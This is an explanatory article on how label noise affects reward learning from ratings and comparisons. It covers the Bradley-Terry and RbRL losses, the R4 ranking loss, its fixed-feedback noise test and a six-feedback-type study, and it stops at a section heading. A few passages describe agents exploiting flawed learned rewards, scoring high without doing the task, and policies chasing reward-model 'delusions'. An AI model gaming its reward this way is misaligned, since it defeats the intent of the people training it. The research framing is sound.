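# Testing how well reward learning withstands noisy feedback, with fixed datasets and with online training

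## Reward learning, label noise and the two ways of collecting feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. This works when someone can write down the reward, as with the score of a video game. Nobody knows how to do this for much of what people want from a robot or a chatbot, and an agent can score high on a badly written reward without doing the intended task.

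Reward learning replaces a hand-written reward with human judgement. People rate or compare examples of behaviour. Engineers use these labels to fit a reward model, which assigns a number to each state and action, and then train the agent on those numbers. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the generic algorithm as repeating two phases, first learning the reward and then training the agent.

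Raters make mistakes, and wrong labels make the reward model worse. When feedback is collected during online training, a wrong label also changes what the agent does next, and therefore which behaviour the rater sees next. Some experiments on noisy feedback include this effect and others exclude it, so their results are hard to compare directly.

### From trajectory to policy

A trajectory records the state of the environment and the agent's action at each step of a run. For example, a trajectory in Hopper, a standard test task, records a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling over. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, showed people clips of Hopper, each at most 200 steps long, and asked them to rate each one. Their instructions ranked an immediate fall lowest, then a brief attempt to stand, then a single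 hop, and several hops in a row highest.

Suppose a rater sees three clips. In the first the robot falls immediately, in the second it hops once and falls, and in the third it keeps hopping. The rater marks them bad, neutral and good. Training adjusts the reward model until the sum of its per-step rewards is highest for the third clip and lowest for the first. The agent then practises in the simulator, using the reward model's output in place of a real reward at every step.

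Each label covers a whole clip, but rewards are assigned to single steps, so the fit has to spread every label, including a mistaken one, over the clip's steps. If the rater accidentally marks the first clip good, the fit raises the reward for something in that clip, perhaps the forward lean just before the fall if that is its most distinctive feature.

### Comparisons and ratings

Much of the literature uses comparisons, not ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors two clips of one to two seconds and asked which was better. (They could also answer that the clips were equally good, or that they could not compare them.) To get from such answers to a reward model, the method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$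 for the observation and action at step $t$, and $\hat r$ for the reward model. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Only the difference between the two sums matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

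Fitting means minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. Suppose the model's total for the clip of steady hopping is 2 higher than its total for the clip of the immediate fall, which gives the hopping clip an 88% chance of winning under the formula. A rater who picks the hopping clip adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who picks the fall adds 2.13. The slope of the loss also differs. At that gap, a wrong label pulls the two totals together about seven times as hard as a right label pushes them apart.

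Suppose one clip of a pair is clearly better, and a share ε of the labels on that pair is wrong. Training settles where the gap between the two clips' total rewards is ln((1−ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at 10% errors and 0.4 at 40%. If there are many labels and fewer than half are wrong, random errors therefore shrink the gap but don't change which clip scores higher. With few labels, the order can be reversed by chance. For example, if each pair has three labels and 40% of labels are wrong, the majority is wrong for about 35% of pairs.

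In the plain formula, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the reward gap grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button even on an obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The predicted probability of any answer then never drops below 5%, which caps the loss from a single obviously wrong label at about 3.

A rating is a different kind of label. The rater sees one trajectory at a time and puts it in an ordered class, such as bad, neutral or good. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that comparisons leave out something raters know: each one carries a single bit, and a rater who prefers A to B has no way to add that both are terrible. Their method rescales the model's predicted return for a clip to a number $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1, cuts that range into classes at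 boundaries $\bar R_0, \dots, \bar R_n$, and gives class $i$ the probability

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - \bar R_i)(\tilde R - \bar R_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - \bar R_j)(\tilde R - \bar R_{j+1})}}$$

When $\tilde R$ lies between the two boundaries of a class, the product in the exponent is negative, so the exponent is positive and that class is the most likely. The constant $k$ stands for how noisy the rater is. The loss is again cross-entropy, now over several classes.

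The boundaries come from the data. White and colleagues place them so that the model sorts as many clips into each class as the human did. One wrong rating therefore does two things. It mislabels its own clip, and it slightly shifts a boundary that applies to all the others. (The method of Kharyal and colleagues, called R4, uses only the order of the classes and needs no boundaries.)

### Kinds of label noise

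In most experiments, a label is wrong if it conflicts with the true reward, which is the environment's own reward function and is hidden from the learner. A simulated rater is a program that produces labels from the true reward, with whatever errors the experimenters add. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around such raters. With real people there is no such standard, because nobody can look up the reward function in a rater's head.

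*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives a definition of noise that covers most cases, using a function $N(\tau_1, \tau_2)$ for the probability that the rater gives a pair of trajectories the opposite of the correct label. The noise is uniform if $N$ is the same for every pair. For example, one of the raters in *B-Pref* flips 10% of its answers, whatever the clips show.

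If $N$ varies with the behaviour on screen, the noise is feature-dependent. Li and colleagues give the examples of two clips that look nearly alike and two that differ only in a football so small that the rater overlooks it. A Bradley-Terry rater, which draws its answers at random from the formula above, also makes feature-dependent errors. It errs 47.5% of the time when the true returns of two clips differ by 0.1, and 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. These errors are the mildest kind for a reward model, since the loss function already assumes them.

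With ratings, wrong labels can also differ in how wrong they are. Someone who misjudges a good trajectory is more likely to rate it neutral than bad, so Kharyal and colleagues simulate noise by moving a share of the ratings one class up or down.

Systematic bias is harder to deal with. *B-Pref* includes a short-memory rater that discounts each step by a factor of 0.9 per step from the end of the clip, so a moment 25 steps before the end counts about 7% as much as the last one. The rater has no randomness, so if it gets a pair wrong, it gets that pair wrong every time, and $N$ for that pair is 1. The argument about shrinking gaps then fails, because wherever $N$ exceeds one half, more labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

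### Two meanings of "offline"

Papers on this subject use "offline" for two separate decisions, and a reader who mixes them up will misread the results.

Experimenters choose between fixed and online feedback. With fixed feedback, also called offline feedback, they collect all the trajectories for labelling before they train the reward model. With online feedback, raters repeatedly label the agent's behaviour while it trains.

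The other concerns the policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning a policy from a dataset collected once and never changed during training. The agent does not act in the environment until training is over. An older name is batch reinforcement learning, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids it because some authors also use "batch" for methods that gather new data between rounds.

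Whether feedback is fixed or collected online is independent of whether the policy trains by acting or from recordings. In the runs that Kharyal and colleagues call offline, the feedback is fixed, but the agent still trains by acting in the simulator. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), raters compare clips from a stored dataset, and the policy learns from the same dataset. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) covers the remaining combination, online feedback for a policy that trains without acting in the environment. Its method learns a model of the environment from recordings, runs candidate policies inside that model, and collects preferences on the resulting trajectories.

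| | Policy learns by acting | Policy learns from recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed feedback** | R4 in its offline-feedback runs, Kharyal and colleagues | OPRL, Shin and colleagues |
| **Online feedback** | The 2017 human-preferences method, Christiano and colleagues | Sim-OPRL, Pace and colleagues |

Some work does not fit entirely in one cell. OPRL requests labels a few at a time, choosing the pairs of recorded clips on which its reward models disagree most. A wrong label can therefore influence which clips it selects next, but cannot add new behaviour to the dataset. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, trained robot policies only on stored data, then ran them on the real robot, added the new recordings to the dataset and labelled some of those too. The project as a whole was therefore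 not offline, although each round of training was.

Which clips get labels matters a lot even without added noise. On a simulation of sepsis patients, Pace and colleagues counted the preference queries needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. OPRL's more selective variant needed 642 on recorded clips, and Sim-OPRL needed 225. A third method, which could run its policies in the real environment, needed 75, but it also benefited from learning how the environment behaves as it went.

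### The loop

In the hopper example with online feedback, a rater early in training wrongly marks a headlong dive as better than a wobbly stand. The updated reward model gives more reward for leaning forward, so the policy trained on it dives more often, and the next batch of clips is full of dives. The rater now ranks dives against each other, and hopping, which the robot might have reached from a stable stand, may not appear for a long time. The agent can end up worse even if every later label is correct. Part of the loss in performance comes from the wrong label itself (the label effect) and part from the changed set of clips (the data effect).

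The error can also affect the rewards assigned to past experience. Lee and colleagues describe how PEBBLE, a widely used preference method, stores the agent's experience and recomputes the reward for all of it after every update of the reward model. This keeps training stable, but a bad update then changes the rewards for all the stored experience.

The same loop can also correct the reward model's errors. In early rounds of their robot project, Cabi and colleagues found policies exploiting "delusions", their term for undesired behaviour to which the reward model gave a high reward. An annotator labelled some of the episodes that showed the problem, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Two or three such rounds per task were typically enough. These corrections were possible only because the flawed policy had been run and its behaviour recorded. Reasoning alone therefore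 can't settle whether online feedback makes the effects of noise worse or better.

With fixed feedback, no label can change which trajectories the raters see. For that reason Kharyal and colleagues used it in their noise test, writing that it "isolates the effect of noise on reward learning". This is true for the reward model but less clearly so for the policy, whose score they report. An agent that trains by acting reaches states that no labelled trajectory contains, where the reward model has to extrapolate. If a few wrong labels have raised the predicted reward in some of those states, the agent can learn to stay there, and no rater will see it happen. Offline reinforcement learning also removes this exploration, but the result then depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the recordings include what a good policy would do.

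### Two yardsticks

Experimenters measure the damage from noise either in the reward model or in a policy trained on it. They usually test the reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that it orders correctly. They test the policy by its true return, the return under the hidden true reward. *B-Pref* divides the policy's true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the learned reward was as good as the true one.

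Accuracy is easier to measure than the return but predicts it only roughly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models for a language model by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and trained policies on the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 when the policy picked the best-scoring of several answers, and 0.61 when it was trained with reinforcement learning. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

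This is partly because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model, if the model gives nearly the same reward to everything the policy is currently likely to produce. Random label flips shrink the gaps in this way. Rescaling the rewards to a constant spread, as Christiano and colleagues did, corrects this if all the gaps shrink by the same proportion, but not if the shrinkage mostly affects certain kinds of behaviour.

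Measuring the learned reward and measuring the trained agent can rank two methods in opposite order. On the running task cheetah-run, Kharyal and colleagues measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. PEBBLE scored 0.88 and R4 scored 0.60, but the agent trained with R4 reached a true return of 748, against 464 for PEBBLE. The test used trajectories from training, and a better agent produces different trajectories, which may explain some of the reversal.

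## A fixed set of noisy ratings: the R4 experiment

The most direct way to measure the effect of noisy labels is to keep the trajectories fixed and corrupt only the labels. Kharyal and colleagues did this in an appendix to the paper that introduced R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL). They moved a growing share of the ratings into a neighbouring class, fitted a reward model to the noisy ratings, and trained a new agent on that model. R4 with 80% noise performed about as well as RbRL, an older rating method, with 10% noise.

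Moving 80% of the ratings by one class leaves most of the order between trajectories intact, and R4 uses only that order. The result therefore doesn't show that R4 is nearly immune to bad labels.

### How R4 learns from ratings

R4's loss function is the ranking mean squared error. One step of training goes like this:

1. Draw one trajectory from each rating class. With four classes, the draw contains trajectories rated 0, 1, 2 and 3.
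2. Add up the reward model's output over the steps of each trajectory, discounting later steps. This gives four predicted returns.
3. Rank the predicted returns from lowest to highest.
4. Square the difference between each trajectory's rank and its rating, and average the squares.

Number the trajectories in a draw from 1 to $n$, where $n$ is the number of classes, and write $c_i$ for the rating of trajectory $i$ and $\rho_i$ for its rank. The loss is

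$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(\rho_1 - c_1)^2 + (\rho_2 - c_2)^2 + \dots + (\rho_n - c_n)^2}{n}$$

Kharyal and colleagues give an example, counting from 1 instead of 0, in which three trajectories are rated 2, 3 and 1 but the model ranks them 1, 3 and 2. The second trajectory's rank matches its rating and the other two are each off by one, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Training raises the first trajectory's predicted return and lowers the third's until they swap places. In practice, R4 makes 64 draws per update because a single draw can give a biased gradient.

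Ordinary ranks would not work in step 3. A small change in a predicted return doesn't alter its rank unless it overtakes another one, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it. R4 instead uses the soft ranks that Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*. In their quadratic version, sloping segments replace the jumps, and the regularisation strength controls how wide the slopes are. With only two trajectories and a strength of 1, the value in R4's experiments, predicted returns that differ by 0.5 give soft ranks of 0.25 and 0.75. If the returns differ by 1 or more, the soft ranks are exactly 0 and 1.

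At the same strength, the soft ranks are flat once all the predicted returns in a draw differ from each other by more than 1, so a wrong rating in that draw contributes no gradient. Under the cross-entropy loss for comparisons, however, a wrong label produces a larger gradient the more clearly the model's prediction contradicts it.

With exact ranks, R4's loss can also take another form. Expanding the squares gives

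$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{\text{misordered pairs}} |c_i - c_j|$$

where the sum runs over the pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their ratings. In the three-trajectory example there is one such pair, with ratings 2 and 1, and the formula again gives 0.67. So each draw works as a set of comparisons weighted by the gap in ratings. Ranking a 0 above a 3 adds three times as much to the loss as ranking a 0 above a 1.

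Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with correct ratings and exact ranks, a reward function minimises this loss if and only if it gives every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. They extend the proof to soft ranks close enough to the exact ones. Returns within a class can have any spacing.

### The older method, RbRL

RbRL is the rating-based method of White and colleagues, with its class boundaries taken from the data. For example, if 25 of 100 clips have the lowest rating, RbRL sorts the clips by predicted return and puts the first boundary halfway between the 25th and 26th lowest values.

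The predicted probability of a class peaks when a trajectory's return lies halfway between that class's two boundaries. Training therefore pushes trajectories with the same rating towards the same return, even if some are better than others. Kharyal and colleagues show that the true reward function can fail to minimise this loss. Their counterexample is a class whose true returns all lie slightly above the midpoint. White and colleagues noted that RbRL also doesn't try to tell apart trajectories with the same rating, so it may learn a coarser reward than a comparison method would.

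R4 sets no target return for a class. Whether this makes it more tolerant of wrong ratings is a question for experiment.

### The noise test

The task was Inverted Double Pendulum, in which two poles are hinged end to end on top of a cart. The policy pushes the cart left or right along a rail to keep both poles up. According to the *Inverted Double Pendulum* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, the software library that maintains the task, the policy gets 10 points for every step on which the poles are up, minus small penalties for position and speed. An episode ends when the tip of the upper pole drops to a height of 1 metre, or after 1,000 steps. The position penalty is at least 0.64 per step even when the pendulum is perfectly upright, so the best possible return is about 9,360.

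Kharyal and colleagues first trained an agent on the true reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and stored the trajectories it produced during training. They sorted these into four classes by true return and took the same number from each. To add noise, they picked a share η of the trajectories at random and moved each one's rating up or down by one class, with equal probability. They then trained a reward model on the noisy ratings, froze it, and used it to train a new SAC agent from scratch in the simulator. At this stage, they used the true reward only to score the new agent.

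They also chose fixed feedback because online feedback requires decisions about how often to ask for ratings and which trajectories to show, and these decisions could obscure the difference between the two loss functions. In the fixed setting, R4 and RbRL learn from the same trajectories.

The choice of task also made the comparison fairer. Without noise, agents trained with R4 reached an average final return of 9,212 and those trained with RbRL reached 8,486, a difference that could easily be due to chance with five runs each (p = 0.31). On the other two tasks in the fixed-feedback experiments, R4 had a large lead even without noise. In Half Cheetah, for example, R4 reached 3,638 and RbRL reached 1,746.

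Still, the two methods differed even without noise. The area under the learning curve, which is larger when a method learns quickly, was 441,943 for R4 and 206,677 for RbRL, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). RbRL's final returns also varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,240 against R4's 273. Part of any gap between the two methods' learning curves under noise therefore existed without it.

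R4's performance fell as η rose, but its agents still learned at high noise levels, while RbRL failed even at low ones. The paper reports these results only as learning curves, so there is no exact figure for how much each extra 10% of noise lowered returns. Some failures may be unrelated to noise. In a separate check of R4 on this task, which varied the regularisation strength between 0.065 and 1, 17% of runs did not learn a successful policy.

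This is also an easy task for a reward model. The true return is almost proportional to how long the poles stay up, so a model that gave the same positive reward at every step would rank nearly all the trajectories correctly and would train an agent to balance. A noisy reward model is therefore useful here as long as it ranks long episodes above short ones. The noise comparison included R4 and RbRL but not a constant reward. Including one would have shown how much of the performance at 80% noise depended on the ratings. Half Cheetah would have been a harder test because all its episodes have the same length.

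### What 80% noise amounts to

The paper does not state what happens when a trajectory in the lowest class should move down, or one in the highest class should move up. The simplest assumption is that it stays in its class, so half of the intended moves in those two classes have no effect. At η = 80%, this assumption gives the following ratings.

| True class | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Average rating |
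|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.6 |

Only 60% of all ratings are wrong, and none is wrong by more than one class. So a trajectory from class 0 can never get a higher rating than one from class 2 or 3.

Because R4 learns only from the order of ratings, the share of pairs in the wrong order is a better measure of the damage. At 80% noise, the ratings of two trajectories from different true classes are in the right order 73% of the time, equal 19% of the time and reversed 8% of the time. R4 never compares trajectories with equal ratings, because each draw contains one trajectory per rating class. About 10% of the remaining pairs are in the wrong order.

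By this measure, "80% noise" on neighbouring ratings is about as severe as flipping 10% of the labels in a comparison dataset. It is arguably milder, because every reversed pair comes from neighbouring classes, where a mistake does the least harm. A reward model trained with 80% of its comparison labels flipped, by contrast, would learn to prefer the worse behaviour.

The same arithmetic makes RbRL's failure more surprising. At η = 10%, only about one pair in 800 is reversed and about 5% are tied, so the data still contain nearly all the information about order.

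### Why the order can survive

Kharyal and colleagues offer an explanation for R4's tolerance. Take a trajectory with rank $\rho$ and noisy rating $c$, and let $\mu$ be the average rating it would get if the noisy rater labelled it many times. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\rho - c)^2\right] = (\rho - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The variance of the ratings doesn't depend on the reward model, so training can only reduce the other part of the loss, which is smallest when the trajectory's rank equals its average rating. If better trajectories have higher average ratings, the learned order is right, no matter how often individual ratings are wrong.

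In the four-class case at 80% noise, the averages are 0.4, 1, 2 and 2.6, which are closer together than the true classes but in the right order. For a noise level η, written as a fraction, the averages are η/2, 1, 2 and 3 − η/2, which stay in order even at η = 1. So under this assumption, no noise level in the test could have violated the condition R4 needs to work. The test could check whether a limited number of noisy ratings is enough in practice.

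Other kinds of error violate the condition. If a rater misread the scale 80% of the time, swapping 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, the average ratings for trajectories that deserved 0, 1, 2 and 3 would be 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, and R4 would learn the order backwards. Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial ratings might harm their method. A more ordinary bias, such as consistently overrating one flashy but useless movement, could also make R4 rank the trajectories that contain it wrongly.

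The argument assumes an average rating $\mu$ over many labels per trajectory, but each trajectory in the experiment's dataset has only one label, and a wrong label is wrong every time R4 draws it. Errors can therefore average out only across similar trajectories, which works if the reward model is too simple to memorise individual wrong ratings. The model in the pendulum test had only one hidden layer of ten units. A large network trained for longer might fit the wrong ratings too, and the argument would then be a weaker reason to expect R4 to withstand noise.

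As Kharyal and colleagues point out, the analysis also leaves out how R4 picks its trajectories. R4 draws one trajectory from each rated class, which may differ from the trajectory's true class. At 80% noise, under the same assumption about the end classes, only about one draw in 70 contains four correctly rated trajectories. By itself, this does no harm on average. The four rated classes stay equal in size, so R4 draws every trajectory equally often, and the pairwise form of the loss still favours the order of the average ratings.

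That changes if trajectories in the end classes always move inwards, so that a 0 picked for noise always becomes a 1. Fewer trajectories are then rated 0 or 3, and R4 draws each of them more often. At η = 90%, the average ratings of the four true classes would be 0.9, 1, 2 and 2.1, still in the right order. But 82% of the trajectories rated 0 would come from class 1, and R4 would draw each of them 2.6 times as often as a trajectory rated 1. Working through the pairs shows that the loss is then lowest when the model reverses the order of the bottom two classes and of the top two. At 80%, the right order still gives the lowest loss, but by a small margin. Whether the expected-rating argument holds at the highest noise levels can therefore depend on how noise moves trajectories in the end classes, which the paper doesn't specify.

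### Why RbRL may fail so early

Noise of 10% barely disturbs the order of the trajectories, so RbRL probably fails because of how it learns. One possible cause is its cross-entropy loss. White and colleagues give an illustration with four classes of equal width and a noise constant $k$ of 30. With these settings, for a trajectory in the middle of the top class, a rating one class too low pulls the predicted return down about 6.5 times as hard as a correct rating pushes it up. However, at η = 10% only one in 20 ratings in the top class is too low, so the correct ratings still easily outweigh the wrong ones. The imbalance makes training less stable, but it doesn't obviously explain a collapse.

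*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces Soft-TAC, a loss for learning from comparisons that levels off when the reward model strongly disagrees with a label. The paper proves that, in the limit where this loss counts misordered pairs, the best reward function is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones. The proof assumes that fewer than half the labels for any given pair are wrong and that some reward function the model can represent fits all the clean labels. It also relies on a symmetry that cross-entropy lacks. R4's loss with exact ranks also counts misordered pairs, but weights them by the gap in ratings.

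Muslimani and colleagues also compared cross-entropy with Soft-TAC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They fitted the weight on forward progress in a reward function, using 1,429 comparisons in which the faster lap was always labelled as the better one. The weight settled at 0.5 with cross-entropy and at 7.0 with Soft-TAC, and the agents trained with Soft-TAC drove faster laps. The labels were correct, but the simple reward model could not fit all of them. Under cross-entropy, the steep gradients from the comparisons the model got wrong cancelled those from the comparisons it got right. Wrong labels could plausibly have the same effect.

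Luu, Lee and colleagues tested RbRL's own loss more directly in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that takes images as well as text, to rate the behaviour of a simulated robot arm while it trained. RbRL was unstable with these ratings, so they made two main changes. They replaced cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which limits the influence of any single rating, and made sure every training batch contained all the rating classes, with extra weight on the rare ones. Both changes helped, and the new loss helped most. Label smoothing, a common remedy that assumes a fixed rate of random errors, did not help on the drawer-opening task where they tried it.

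Luu and colleagues ran each variant only three times and did not control how many ratings were wrong, so their results cannot be placed on the scale of η. The results still suggest that R4's advantage over RbRL might come from the upper limit on its loss and the presence of every class in each draw, rather than from ranking itself. These two features correspond to the changes Luu and colleagues made, the absolute-error loss and balanced batches. Adding a version of RbRL with both changes to the pendulum test would help to show whether they explain R4's advantage.

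### The online runs

Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with online feedback, on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They compared it with RbRL and with PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, which learn from comparisons. R4 reached a higher final return than every other method on four of the six tasks. On walker-walk, for example, it reached 737, compared with 627 for QPA, the next best, and 77 for RbRL. On the two tasks with a four-legged robot, R4 and RbRL reached about the same final return.

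The simulated rater in these runs always placed a clip in the class that matched its true return, with no added noise. The results are strong evidence that R4 uses correct ratings well, but they don't show how well it handles wrong ones.

The pendulum result may not carry over to the online version of R4, which has several extra parts through which a wrong rating could spread. It collects ratings most often at the start of training, so early mistakes make up a large share of the data for some time. It also uses the reward model to choose what the rater sees. From the latest 50 trajectories, it draws a third of its sample from the 30% with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the other 70%. It then cuts a 50-step clip from each sampled trajectory, half the time at random and half where the predicted return is highest. If a wrong rating has inflated the predicted reward for some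 movement, the rater will see more of that movement even before the policy changes.

The rating classes also change during training. On walker-walk, the first 40 ratings use narrow classes, with boundaries at true returns of 0, 10, 20 and so on. Later, the boundaries are at 0, 30, 60, 100, 200 and upwards. An error of one class is therefore a small misjudgement early on but can be a large one later, so the amount of noise would vary even if η were fixed. Like PEBBLE, R4 recalculates the rewards of all the agent's stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

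Kharyal and colleagues tried removing R4's special query schedule and trajectory sampling, and on two of three tasks it performed about as well without either. That test also used only correct ratings, so we can't tell from it whether these parts reduce or increase the harm from wrong ones. Frequent early queries, for instance, might let later ratings correct a mistake sooner.

The paper's scores for how well each learned reward ranks trajectories, including those given earlier for cheetah-run, don't fill the gap either. Each score is a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is the number of trajectory pairs that two reward functions put in the same order minus the number on which they disagree, divided by a total adjusted for ties. On humanoid-stand, R4's reward model scored 0.63 when compared with the true reward, and RbRL's scored −0.01.

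Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that in practice the coefficient covers a finite subset of trajectories that someone has to choose. Here, each method was scored on its own training trajectories. On humanoid-stand, R4's agent reached a return of 537 and RbRL's reached 5, so RbRL's reward model had to rank many trajectories that were almost equally bad, while R4's could score well by distinguishing a standing robot from a fallen one. The scores therefore reflect the quality of both the reward model and the data its agent produced. Scoring every reward model on one shared set of trajectories would remove that problem, but measuring noise tolerance would still require wrong ratings during online training. The paper's study with human raters, whose ratings were imperfect in their own ways, also used a fixed set of clips.

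## Six kinds of feedback under the same noise

The R4 test covered one kind of label on one task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, used one setting to control the noise in all of them, and compared the results on six simulated robots. More noise generally made the learned reward less like the true one, but the return of the agent trained on it often stayed about as high and sometimes rose.

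### How the feedback was made

| Feedback | What the simulated rater provides | What the noise changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for one clip | The score |
| Comparison | Which of two clips is better | The two returns, before the choice |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour | The recorded states and actions |
| Correction | An expert's improved version of a clip | The two returns, before the choice |
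| Description | A reward value for a group of similar state-action pairs | The value |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups is better | The two values, before the choice |

The clips were up to 50 steps long and came from 20 saved stages in the training of four expert agents per task, so they ranged from clumsy to skilled. For ratings, Metz and colleagues divided the range of returns into ten equal intervals. For demonstrations and corrections, they restarted the simulator from a saved state, let the experts act from there and kept the best attempt. For descriptions, a clustering algorithm sorted the state-action pairs into groups, and each label gave the average reward of one group.

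The reward models learned from ratings and descriptions by minimising the squared error between prediction and label. For the other four feedback types, they used the cross-entropy loss for comparisons. A demonstration, for example, counted as a comparison in which the expert clip was preferred to a clip of random behaviour.

Each task had five datasets of 10,000 clips or 10,000 groups. Metz and colleagues trained a reward model once, froze it, and then trained a new agent by letting it act in the simulator. They ran each noise level three times. The feedback was fixed, and its coverage was unusually good because the clips included expert behaviour. Such clips would not be available for a new task, because there would be no expert agents to record.

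### One noise scale

A single number β sets the noise for all six types. For a clip that deserves the rating $v$, the noisy rating is a random draw

$$\tilde v \sim \mathcal{N}_T(\mu = v,\ \sigma = 10\beta,\ 1,\ 10)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_T$ is a normal distribution centred on $v$ with standard deviation 10β, cut off so that every draw falls between 1 and 10. Metz and colleagues used values of β from 0.1 to 3.

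For comparisons, they applied the same kind of noise to the clips' returns, with a standard deviation of β times the range of returns in the dataset. The simulated rater then picked the clip with the higher noisy return. If we ignore the cut-off, two clips whose true returns differ by Δ get the wrong label with probability

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At β = 0.1, a pair that differs by 5% of the range gets the wrong label 36% of the time, and a pair that differs by 30% of the range gets it 1.7% of the time. Random flips, like those of one *B-Pref* rater, would hit both pairs equally often. (The closest pairs of all are missing, because Metz and colleagues dropped any pair whose returns were nearly equal.) They acknowledge that their scheme may underestimate human error, since people also misclick or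 misunderstand the task.

At higher noise levels, errors also occur in pairs that are not close. The following figures are calculated from the noise scheme, including the cut-off.

| β | Average rating of a clip that deserves 10 | Average rating of a clip that deserves 1 | Best and worst clip compared wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 1.8 | almost never |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 22% |
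| 0.75 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 1.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 46% |
| 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 49% |

Metz and colleagues describe the rating noise as a user confusing two neighbouring ratings, which fits β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, a clip that deserves a 1 gets a higher score than a clip that deserves a 10 about 26% of the time, which could never happen in the R4 test. Once the standard deviation exceeds the length of the scale, the draw is close to uniform whatever rating the clip deserves, so raising β from 1.5 to 3 does little further damage.

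### Which types lost accuracy and which lost return

Metz and colleagues measured accuracy by correlating each learned reward with the true reward on separate validation data. In HalfCheetah, a running task, and Walker2d, a walking task, the correlation fell most for rewards learned from ratings and comparisons as noise increased. It was more stable for rewards learned from descriptions. Rewards learned from demonstrations started with a lower correlation and lost less of it. The other four tasks showed similar patterns.

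Returns depended more on the task. Agents in Hopper and HalfCheetah tolerated noise fairly well, while those in Swimmer, where a jointed chain propels itself through a fluid, were more sensitive. Descriptions were again the most robust type of feedback. Noise in them strongly affected agents only in Swimmer, where it raised returns above those of agents trained on error-free descriptions. Metz and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them, and with three runs per noise level, the smaller differences between feedback types could be due to chance.

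Descriptions may lead because they make the reward model's task easier, rather than because they resist noise in general. The model has to spread a rating over up to 50 steps, while a description gives a reward value for what amounts to a single step, so much of the problem is solved before noise is added. Descriptions are also the least realistic of the six kinds of feedback, and Metz and colleagues concede that collecting them from real people would be difficult.

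When Metz and colleagues trained on smaller samples of error-free feedback, comparisons still worked relatively well, but ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. Errors average out better over 10,000 labels than over a few hundred, so the noise results may understate the harm from errors in projects with few labels.

### When noise improved the agent

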